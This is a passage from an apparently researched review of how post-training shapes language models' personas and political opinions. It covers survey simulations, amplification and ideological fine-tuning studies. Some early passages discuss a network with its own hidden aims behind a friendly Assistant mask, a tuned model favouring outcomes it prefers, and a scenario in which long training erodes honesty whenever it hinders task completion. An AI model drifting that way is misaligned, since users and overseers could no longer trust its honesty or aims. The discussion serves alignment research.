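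Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. They describe a range of possibilities that differ in how much the network does besides simulating personas. At one end, the network runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other end, it has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. People in the field illustrate this second possibility with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

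An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism, called a router, that chooses a persona for each occasion. For example, a base model might have two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no persona is lying. A router could similarly use a different existing persona for each political topic. The model's view on each topic would then come from an existing persona, but its views across topics would combine those of several personas.

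Some of the evidence in their essay counts against the strictest form of the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a message in which a user promises to give it a probability problem if a coin lands heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model tends to prefer the probability problem. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

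The Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands, and the user reports the result, so training on the Assistant's answers had changed predictions about something other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, which would leave most of their theory intact, but they also acknowledge explanations in which the network itself has acquired preferences. They also report that tuned models contain a small number of internal features that the base models lack.

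### The dispute over heavier reinforcement learning

One argument for the persona selection model is that post-training adds little to what a base model can already do. Marks and colleagues describe the evidence for this as poor and mixed. They cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but also Donoway and colleagues, whose small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the argument to weaken as developers scale up post-training, because if post-training can teach new abilities at all, much more of it should teach more of them. Reinforcement learning can even produce goal-directed behaviour with no pretraining, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples.

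Marks and colleagues have a second argument that may hold for longer. A base model can already simulate people with many different goals, and most post-training trains the model to behave in ways that a helpful, knowledgeable person could. It is therefore easier to fit the training data by adapting an existing persona than by building something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This could stop being true if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Marks and colleagues saw no decline in how well their theory predicted assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression and not a measurement.

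A commenter in the online discussion was more doubtful, and described a scenario in which early training gives a model a helpful, harmless and honest identity that long training on practical tasks then gradually distorts. The meaning of "honest" might change so that it no longer gets in the way of completing a task, or aims that were once useful for helping people might become aims in themselves. The commenter thought the same Assistant would remain throughout, rather than being replaced by another persona or a hidden agent, but that the distinction between the Assistant and the network would break down. One of the essay's authors restated this as a prediction that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would less and less resemble any persona in the pretraining data.

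The two sides disagree about which part of the formula changes. Selection moves weight between fixed personas. In the commenter's scenario, the weight could stay the same while the selected persona changed into something the base model had never represented. The model would then be learning a new viewpoint, starting from that persona, and a test early in training could give a different answer from a test at the end.

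Text about earlier assistants enters the pretraining data of later models. Marks and colleagues note that this may gradually build a concept of an AI assistant for new models to draw on. If heavy reinforcement learning produced an assistant with an unprecedented set of opinions, and people published enough of its conversations, the next base model could learn those opinions in pretraining, and fine-tuning would only have to select them.

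## Surveys and prompts given to models before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects a viewpoint the model already holds, a prompt should be able to get the base model to express that viewpoint before fine-tuning. Survey questions are a convenient way to test this because polling organisations have already recorded thousands of people's answers. A researcher can put the same question to a base model and its fine-tuned version, with or without a description of the person the model should answer as, and compare the results with the answers of real groups.

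### Simulated survey respondents

GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, provided early evidence that one model can answer from many viewpoints. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the background details of real participants in American surveys into short first-person texts for GPT-3 to complete. In one, a young, white, upper-class man says he is conservative and a strong Republican, and the text stops just before he lists four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For a strong Democrat describing Republicans, it supplied "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic".

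The texts also correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the population. If B stands for a background and V for a vote, the share of the vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. GPT-3 supplies the first factor, and a representative survey supplies the second. In terms of the mixture formula, the researcher overrides the model's own weights for its speakers and puts the population's weights in their place.

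Argyle and colleagues then showed 7,675 of the four-word lists, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to 2,873 human judges. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This is good evidence that GPT-3's lists were realistic, but weaker evidence that it held viewpoints. The prompt had already named the man's party, so GPT-3 could have relied on a stereotype of how Republicans talk to produce "Socialist". Two further studies by Argyle and colleagues test more directly for viewpoints, defined as sets of correlated answers. They compared the relationships among background, attitudes and reported behaviour in GPT-3's answers with those in the human data, and found similar patterns.

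A more recent experiment left political labels out of the prompt. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, used a survey of 3,880 Czech adults to reconstruct the 2021 parliamentary election. Each prompt described a respondent by ten facts, such as age, education, district, household income and interest in politics, and ended, in Czech, with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of each) returned a probability that the person had voted and a probability for each party. Neruda and colleagues multiplied each party's probability by the probability of voting and added up the results over all respondents.

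The best models missed the parties' actual shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, about as close as good pre-election polls. However, GPT-4.1 missed by only 0.5 points when Neruda and colleagues asked it for the result directly, so the national totals aren't evidence that it worked out votes from people's backgrounds. The differences between respondents are more informative. When GPT-4o gave someone a high probability of voting for one of the two main opposition coalitions, it tended to give them a high probability of voting for the other as well (a correlation of 0.76). Support for one of those coalitions had a correlation of −0.81 with support for ANO, the prime minister's party. Surveys of how voters moved between parties show the same two blocs.

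GPT-3 had only been through pretraining, so it must have learned to answer as Republicans and Democrats then. The four models in the Czech experiment had been fine-tuned and could still answer as many kinds of voter. OpenAI has not released their base versions, so the experiment cannot show whether they learned to do this in pretraining or later.

Some viewpoints are also harder to elicit than others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families to play political roles while answering the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The larger models kept the roles more distinct. But when the role was both left-wing and authoritarian, most models failed to move in the authoritarian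 direction. They may lack a coherent left-wing authoritarian persona, or the prompt may have been too weak to bring one out.

### The shift after human feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of base and tuned models on survey questions. It uses OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. To obtain a model's opinion, they gave it a question with lettered answers and looked at the probability of each letter as the next token. They set aside the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one, and compared refusals separately.

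They then measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into a group's. Moving it from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" costs one step, and moving it to "not at all" costs three. If a question has N answers and this cost, called the Wasserstein distance, is W, the agreement on that question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

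Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since superseded. Answers from davinci, the largest base version of GPT-3, were about equally similar to those of conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, the similarity scores were 0.683 for conservatives and 0.721 for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. They relied on the companies' incomplete descriptions to decide which models were tuned, so the comparison is less controlled than one between two known versions of the same model.

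The tuned model's scores fell for both liberals and conservatives, and it counts as more liberal only because it moved further from conservatives than from liberals. Part of the fall may have nothing to do with political direction. A model scores higher when it spreads its answers as people do, so it can lose agreement with every group just by becoming more certain. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that chooses each answer 25% of the time has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from the group and scores 0.83. A model that always chooses the group's most popular answer has a distance of 1 and scores 0.67.

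Text-davinci-003's answers had moved towards one side and become less varied. For instance, it assigned a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden, although many Democrats did not approve of him.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models with prompts, for example by telling them to answer as a Democrat would. Most models moved modestly closer to the group named in the prompt, but the groups they had represented worst remained badly represented.

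### The loss of variety

More recent work separates the loss of variety from the change of direction, and identifies the training stage at which variety is lost. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, through the three stages that turned it into Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage the model answered 10,000 questions as particular World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries. A description of about 60 words gave each respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated population varied as much as the real one.

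The ratio was 1.22 for the base model and 0.59 after SFT. It rose slightly to 0.64 after DPO and ended at 0.60. Nearly all the narrowing happened during SFT, which trained the model as a general assistant and was unrelated to the survey. SFT barely improved accuracy. The model gave the same answer as the real respondent 50.3% of the time before SFT and 51.2% afterwards, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time.

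Some of the variety in the base model's answers was probably noise. They varied more than people's answers do and were on average 1.12 points away from the real respondent's answer, compared with 0.93 after SFT. But in each country, the base model's answers as a whole were closer to the real distribution than those of any later version. It had roughly the right mix of opinions but often assigned them to the wrong people. Ziaei also used different prompts, giving the base model plain text to complete and the tuned versions a chat.

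The missing answers might still be there as less probable options. If so, raising the temperature should bring them back, because it makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. Ziaei tried this on two models further trained on survey answers. For the one built on Tülu 3, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The alternatives had almost no probability left under that prompt. A different prompt might have brought them back, but Ziaei did not test prompts that ask for diverse answers.

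*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking a model for the same information. In emulation, the model answers repeatedly as an individual, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model predicts what percentage of people choose each answer. The study used 59 of Pew's questions about the economy and three pairs of base and tuned models. It covered the public as a whole and six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Assuming that people split evenly among the answers would give 0.582.

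| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The tuned models were worse at answering as individuals, and two of them did worse than an even split, but they predicted the percentages at least as well as the base models. Post-training had evidently not removed the information about what different people think, although the models no longer reproduced it when they answered as those people. This resembles the distinction Dierking and colleagues draw between recognising a viewpoint and adopting it, but it isn't the same, because a model could contain the result of a poll as a fact without being able to argue like anyone who took part in it.

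Differences between groups remained after fine-tuning, but the tuned models exaggerated them. The differences in their answers were about twice as large as in the real data, while the base models' were about 70% as large. The base models also better reproduced which groups are close to each other and which are far apart.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the persona selection model could explain this. A base model asked to speak as a Republican would draw directly on its Republican speakers. A tuned model would first become the Assistant, who then plays a Republican, and one character imitating others would produce less variety than many different speakers. They also mention a simpler explanation that doesn't involve personas, in which post-training makes every answer more predictable.

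The exaggerated differences are consistent with both explanations. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, the difference is 20 points. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will have all the Democrats supporting it and all the Republicans opposing it, a difference of 100 points. This exaggeration can occur without an Assistant imitating each group. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding out at which stage the variety in answers disappears and whether all the simulated speakers pass through the same representation inside the network.

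### Neutral answers and changes of direction

For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 X posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from governing parties and their allies and half from the opposition. For each post, a model had to identify the politician's position and then choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". They repeated this with five wordings of the question, which asked about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support.

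In all three model families compared, the tuned model gave more neutral answers than its base version. A separate agreement score measures how consistently a single model answers the same post under the five wordings. It does not compare the base model with the tuned one, or either model with a political party.

| Model | Version | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
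|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| | Tuned | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| | Tuned | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| | Tuned | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Gemma seems much less consistent after tuning, but only when neutral and unsure answers are counted. The tuned Gemma switched between taking a side and declining to take one as the wording changed, but it contradicted itself no more often than before. Excluding neutral and unsure answers also turns Qwen's small drop in consistency into a clear improvement. Llama became more consistent with or without those answers.

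The higher share of neutral answers fits the even-handed voice that Tam found in the tuned Llama. Osman and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for neutrality. But most answers still took a side, and across the tuned models in the study, few neutral answers stayed neutral when the model also had to write a reply to the politician.

Tuning does not push all models in the same direction either. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models choose between a local custom and a personal preference. For example, a guest at a dinner in India wants to start eating while the food is hot but knows that people wait for the host to begin. The model has to decide whether the guest should wait. They built 318,720 such cases from two existing collections of cultural norms, varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people and which of them favoured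 the custom.

After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's answers favored personal preferences over custom much more often than its base version's did, and Qwen3 4B's did so somewhat more often. DeepSeek 7B's and Mistral 7B's answers shifted towards custom, with the largest shift in Mistral's. The tuned Llama's answers allowed the personal preference in about a third of cases, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the tuned Mistral.

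The developers' descriptions of their models offer a possible reason. Meta says that it tuned Llama to be helpful and safe, which could favour the wishes of the individual, while Mistral's developers present their model mainly as a demonstration that it can be fine-tuned. Borah and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since such descriptions contain little information about the training data. The comparison does rule out a general rule that fine-tuning makes models more individualistic, or more liberal in that sense. Models tuned on different data ended up with different values, which fits the new-learning account as well as the selection account.

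### Answers that come from the format

A base model continues documents, so it may continue a survey question without answering it. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to respond "yes" or "no" to the claim that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. The base version's most probable continuation was neither word. The fine-tuned version answered "no", but switched to "yes" when they rephrased the claim without changing its meaning.

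They proposed to give the model examples first. Their prompt contains 60 political questions with the answers of one real person, followed by the question of interest, and the model has to predict what that person would say. The examples show a base model what kind of document it is continuing and what an answer looks like. They will also sway its opinion, so Haller and colleagues repeated the procedure with the answers of 192 people, all elected to the Swiss parliament in 2023, and averaged the results. They define bias as

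bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of the politicians who said "yes"

A bias of zero means that the model's average prediction matches the group, whatever the group thinks.

The results were more stable across rephrased questions than without examples, but the method did not work for every model. Even with the 60 examples, the base version of OLMo 7B predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases, which covered seven statements. If these answers were opinions, OLMo would oppose both free markets and environmental protection. The tuned version did little better, predicting "yes" 66 times. The length of the prompt probably affected the base model's answers more than politics did, since the model no longer always predicted "no" when the prompt was shorter.

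The larger Llama shows a subtler version of the problem. Tuning usually changed its bias only slightly, but reversed it on a few statements. On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, the bias of Llama 3.1 70B went from +21 points in the base version to −26.5 in the tuned one. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the base model's average prediction was about 51% and the tuned model's about 3%. Because the base model's prediction was so close to 50%, this method detected no traditional view of the family that tuning could have replaced with a progressive one, even though the bias changed sign.

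The base model's predictions stayed fairly close to 55% for almost every politician and statement, and it predicted only 54.5% of individual answers correctly, compared with 83.9% for the tuned model. But the base model was right 82% of the time on economic redistribution, so it must have been able to use a politician's other answers to work out where he or she stood. On other statements it may have had the same information but leaned too far towards "yes" for the difference to change its answer. Some of what looks like new political understanding after tuning could therefore be better use of the prompt.

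Forced-choice tests are a problem for tuned models too. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Debevc and colleagues gave it to each model under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer labels and other details, and most models' average position was left-wing and libertarian. However, the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the position. It also changed when the models had to reason in free text before choosing.

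Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's scoring rule to find out why some models appear moderate. Only 18 of the statements affect the economic score, and going from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves the score by 1.11 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10. They also rotated the order of the answers and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first option. As a result, a model that always picks the first option, or picks at random, scores in the exact centre. The smallest models scored close to the centre, perhaps only because their answers depended little on what the statements said. A base model could easily look moderate for the same reason. If fine-tuning then made its answers depend more on the statements, the change in its score could be mistaken for a newly learned ideology.

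Open-ended prompts avoid many of these problems. When a model continues an unfinished sentence, as the two versions of Llama did with Medicare, there are no answer letters and no first option to favor. Grief-Albert and colleagues chose free-text answers for this reason. They wrote the base model's prompt as an interview, a format that would have appeared in its pretraining data, and used another language model to sort the replies into Pew's categories. When they repeated the comparison using the probabilities of answer letters, the main result was the same, so the format alone is unlikely to explain it.

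When a model answers in its own words, the difficulty lies in classifying the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with a human expert fairly well but far from perfectly (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Osman and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand and found that it had correctly classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. Mild or qualified opinions are especially hard to classify, and a fine-tuned model writes many of them.

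The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same model and the same post. Osman and colleagues compared them on 2,000 cases with the tuned Gemma. In 1,460 cases, the model gave the same answer to at least four of the five wordings of the multiple-choice question, but its written reply to the politician matched that answer only 59.8% of the time. When they examined 30 of the mismatches, they found refusals only in the multiple-choice answers. In other cases, the written reply addressed a side issue or took a side so cautiously that it was hard to tell. A high refusal rate on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model will withhold its opinions in conversation.

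### What a change in answers can establish

Surveys are most useful for showing that a base model can already express a viewpoint. If the model answers as a group does when the prompt only hints at who is speaking, pretraining must have taught it something about that group's opinions, so fine-tuning cannot have taught it that viewpoint from scratch. GPT-3 meets this standard for the two main American parties. The three base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested meet it for economic opinions, within the limits of their accuracy. A base model that doesn't meet it may still have the viewpoint, as OLMo's 1,222 answers show.

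Surveys can also identify a model's default viewpoint, if the result is consistent across different wordings and formats. Even then, a single position on a scale can mislead. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a national survey, to place the models on the same scales as politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan answers on different topics cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

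Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were about as inconsistent as the typical American voter. The pretraining data would therefore have contained plenty of people with mixed opinions for fine-tuning to select, so the mixture need not be recombination, in which fine-tuning assembles a set of opinions that no group holds. Without results from the base versions, we can't tell whether the mixture was there from the start. Aldahoul and colleagues also doubt that a model has one underlying ideology to measure. They think it has a family of answer patterns, which depend on the role and the instructions in the prompt. A default is then the pattern it gives in response to an ordinary prompt, and researchers have to decide what counts as ordinary.

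Surveys can show that a model's answers changed, but the cause is much harder to establish. For example, a base model might support a policy in 40% of its answers, oppose it in 40% and be neutral in 20%. After fine-tuning, it might be neutral in 70%, with the rest split evenly between support and opposition. The survey would give the same figures whether fine-tuning had given more weight to neutral speakers, suppressed partisan ones, or taught the model a new way to word its answers to such questions.

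More prompting narrows the possibilities a little. If the tuned model can still argue for the policy on request, fine-tuning has not erased that viewpoint. This must be true if fine-tuning suppressed the viewpoint, and it is also compatible with selection. If the base model can write neutral answers on request, it did not need to learn how. Fine-tuning may still have taught it a new way to produce the same words, and a survey would not detect the difference.

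Comparisons of released models are also limited because developers change many things at once. Llama's tuned version was trained on a large number of additional examples on many subjects, and hardly any of them are about gun control or the family. When a tuned model's opinion on one of these subjects changes, nobody outside the company can tell whether an example taught it directly or the change resulted from something else. Finding out requires an experiment in which researchers choose the opinions in the fine-tuning data.

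## Fine-tuning on chosen opinions

Researchers who write the fine-tuning data themselves know which opinions a model was fine-tuned on. Liu and colleagues did this using OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew questions. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used the 200 party questions, 156 questions for the education comparison and 104 for the religion comparison, again keeping only questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed.

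Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions in each set, with 25 rewordings of each question, which gave 2,500 examples for party. They kept the original wordings out of training and used them as test questions. They call the questions used in training "covered" and the ones they held back "uncovered".

The training data had eleven versions, all with the same questions. The share of answers from one group fell from 100% in the first version to 0% in the last, in steps of 10%, and the remaining answers came from the other group.

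Liu and colleagues trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on each version. Training always began with SFT and either stopped there or continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the longer sequences, every stage but the last normally used an even mixture, so most of the final preference came from the last stage.

The experiment has no measure of the models' opinions before training. The three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, whatever the question was about, so Liu and colleagues did not treat these answers as opinions. Their results compare models trained on different mixtures.

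### Amplification

The main measure is again the agreement score, written Agr here, which is 0.5 when a model sides equally often with both groups. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, the amplification score is

Amp = Agr − p, when p is above 0.5

Amp = p − Agr, when p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer on 90% of the questions where it matches either party. Its amplification score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A negative score means the model leans less than its training data, though it may still lean the same way.

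Liu and colleagues average this score over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The larger group's share in those mixtures averages 25 points above one half, so adding 25 points to the average amplification gives the model's average lean towards that group. A model that followed the mixture exactly would lean by 25 points, and one that ignored it would lean by 0. The table shows the converted results. Each range spans the three models' averages over the five training sequences.

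| Groups compared | Average lean, covered questions | Average lean, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 36.5 to 37.1 points | 19.6 to 25.8 points |
| Education | 30.5 to 39.2 points | 7.3 to 13.1 points |
| Religion | 36.6 to 39.1 points | 20.2 to 20.8 points |

On the covered questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. The effect remained when the training data also included up to five times as many general knowledge questions, and when training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small added set.

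However, a model can show amplification on covered questions without having recognised a viewpoint. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer to each question. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, and would therefore score 100%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full answer distributions, and the amplification shrank but did not disappear. This measure places the model between the two groups, which creates a similar problem when the groups are close together. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question. A model that says yes 70% of the time is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, and it gets the maximum score of 1. The two groups' real distributions are similar on many of the party questions, so this measure would also show amplification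 in a model that had only copied a 70% mixture.

The training method affected amplification more than the choice of model or groups did. Sequences ending in GRPO amplified least. For Llama on party, SFT followed by DPO gave an average amplification of 17.9 points, while SFT, DPO and then GRPO gave 0.2. DPO probably left the model so confident that the eight answers GRPO sampled for each question differed too little to teach it much.

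Amplification mostly disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Agreement on the covered questions then roughly followed the mixture, possibly because the reasoning commits the model to one side of each question before it chooses an option, so the mixture appears as different sides on different questions. The reasoning also added new material to training, because GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning examples for SFT and DPO.

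### The questions left out of training

The questions not covered in training are a better test of selection. A model that had only memorised answers should not favour either group on them, but all three models' answers leaned towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. This lean grew mainly as that group's share rose from 50% to 70%, then levelled off.

The mixture formula predicts this levelling off. Suppose a Democratic speaker gives the Democratic majority's answer 60% of the time, and a Republican speaker gives it 40% of the time. Each Democratic answer in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of the Democratic speaker by 1.5, and each Republican answer divides them by 1.5. After 70 Democratic answers and 30 Republican ones, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. The Democratic speaker already has nearly all the weight, so raising the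 share of Democratic answers to 90% could hardly increase it.

The same formula also predicts a much larger lean than Liu and colleagues found. The Democratic speaker's most probable answer is the Democratic majority's answer, so a model that had fully selected this speaker would agree with the Democratic majority on every question not covered in training. The actual models may have leaned less because they were inaccurate about what Democrats think on those questions, or because training taught them many of the covered answers one at a time, with little change in which speaker they imitated.

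The weak result for education fits selection fairly well. Party supporters share opinions across many subjects, so half of a party's answers should help predict the other half. College graduates disagree among themselves about much more, so a model that had learned this from its pretraining data could infer less from their answers.

The results are less informative about the other accounts. A suppressed viewpoint should be easy to restore, but Liu and colleagues had no baseline to show whether either party's views were suppressed at the start. Mixing two groups' answers doesn't test recombination either, because rewordings of the same question could have conflicting answers. To test recombination, researchers would need to train the model on a consistent pattern, such as Democratic answers on guns and Republican answers on taxes, and then check whether it kept each party's views to the assigned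 topic.

### Option numbers and similar questions

Liu and colleagues also tested the models with the options in reverse order, so that the answer numbered 1 was now last. If the models had learned opinions, they should have changed the number and kept the opinion. On the covered questions, they usually kept choosing the same number, so models trained on more Democratic answers now sided more with Republicans. They had apparently learned to associate the questions with numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT alone and considerably after the sequences with further stages. Changing only the instructions around the question made much less difference.

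A learned preference for higher-numbered answers could carry over to uncovered questions. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelical majority's answer has a higher number than the other group's. A model that had learned only this preference would therefore choose the evangelical answer about 67% of the time, a lean of 17 points. If the uncovered questions are similarly unbalanced, the preference alone could account for most of the 20-point lean on religion. Liu and colleagues could test this by reversing the options on the uncovered questions, or by balancing the training questions so that each group's answer has the higher number equally often.

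Similar wording is another possible cause, since the covered and uncovered questions come from the same 15 Pew surveys, where questions about related items often appear in a row.

### Transfer in written answers

Two experiments avoid the problem of option numbers by using written answers. The older one, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), used about 6,000 questions on six subjects: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question and was told to avoid explicit political labels. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 answers about one subject and tested them on all six. They removed training questions that also touched on another subject, so similar wording is a less likely explanation for any shift on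 the other subjects than it is with the Pew data.

GPT-4 classified the new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), so the average could move by at most 2. Both models' answers usually shifted in the intended direction, on the trained subject and on the others. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Some shifts to the right came close to the maximum, although both models initially leaned left.

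The weak point is that GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results. A model could have learned phrases that GPT-4 associates with the right and used them on every subject without changing its position. Chen and colleagues considered this possibility and also gave the models the Political Compass Test, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement but has the problems that Debevc and colleagues found.

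Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used better controls. They wrote three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, one favouring free markets, one favouring the left and one balanced, all in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and measured how far its answers shifted on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. On average, training on the right-leaning set shifted them 0.19 to the right on the judge's scale, and training on the left-leaning set shifted them 0.17 to the left. The model's answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

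Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, perhaps because the original model was to the left of what the researchers considered balanced. Without this control, they might have attributed the whole shift after right-leaning training to the slant of the answers.

The pattern across subjects also appeared in forced-choice questions that a program could score by matching letters, so the judge's preferences can't be the only cause. On OpinionQA, however, the effect was small. The model scored +0.05 before fine-tuning (positive means left), +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The direction of the transfer seems fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

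Tone also mattered. The effect on other subjects was weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's conversational style without changing their content. The mixture formula may explain this, since familiar assistant prose is evidence for the model's existing persona and that persona's views, whereas dry academic prose is evidence for a different persona.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on opinions that no party holds as a set. The 150 training answers were about musical taste, written in the voice of someone who looks down on everything except classical music. The model's political answers changed less consistently than after the economics training, moving right on some subjects and left on others, including the environment. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the persona, since a snobbish music professor does not fit neatly on the political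 right. If the model had learned a general habit of sounding conservative, the shifts should have been more uniform. But a snobbish professor is a familiar type, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the speaker is new to the model.

OpenAI had already post-trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The models' existing knowledge could explain why their opinions on economics and criminal justice shifted together, but the experiments can't separate what the models learned in pretraining from what OpenAI added afterwards.

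### How many examples it takes

If fine-tuning selects a viewpoint the model already holds, a few examples should be enough. Chen and colleagues report that training on 100 answers could shift a model's politics across subjects, and that the shift persisted when slanted answers made up only 2% of the training data. Graham and colleagues obtained about three quarters of the effect of their economics data with 62 questions about business and personal finance, such as how to set prices or forecast revenue.

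In an even smaller case, Liu and colleagues took models that preferred one party and trained them on 40 examples of the other party's answers, using questions from the half they kept out of testing. Across all their trained versions of Llama, this reversed an average of 37% of the answers on the covered questions that had matched the favoured party. Forty examples are too few to state a party's positions on 100 other questions, so the models must have generalised. They could have generalised from the party or from the option numbers.

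If the viewpoint was already in the model, a prompt should also be able to draw it out. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers as examples in its prompt. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, the prompt usually moved the answers in the same direction but by much less, and sometimes hardly at all. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 to express positions from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning brought the models much closer to these positions, while explicit prompts brought them only slightly closer.

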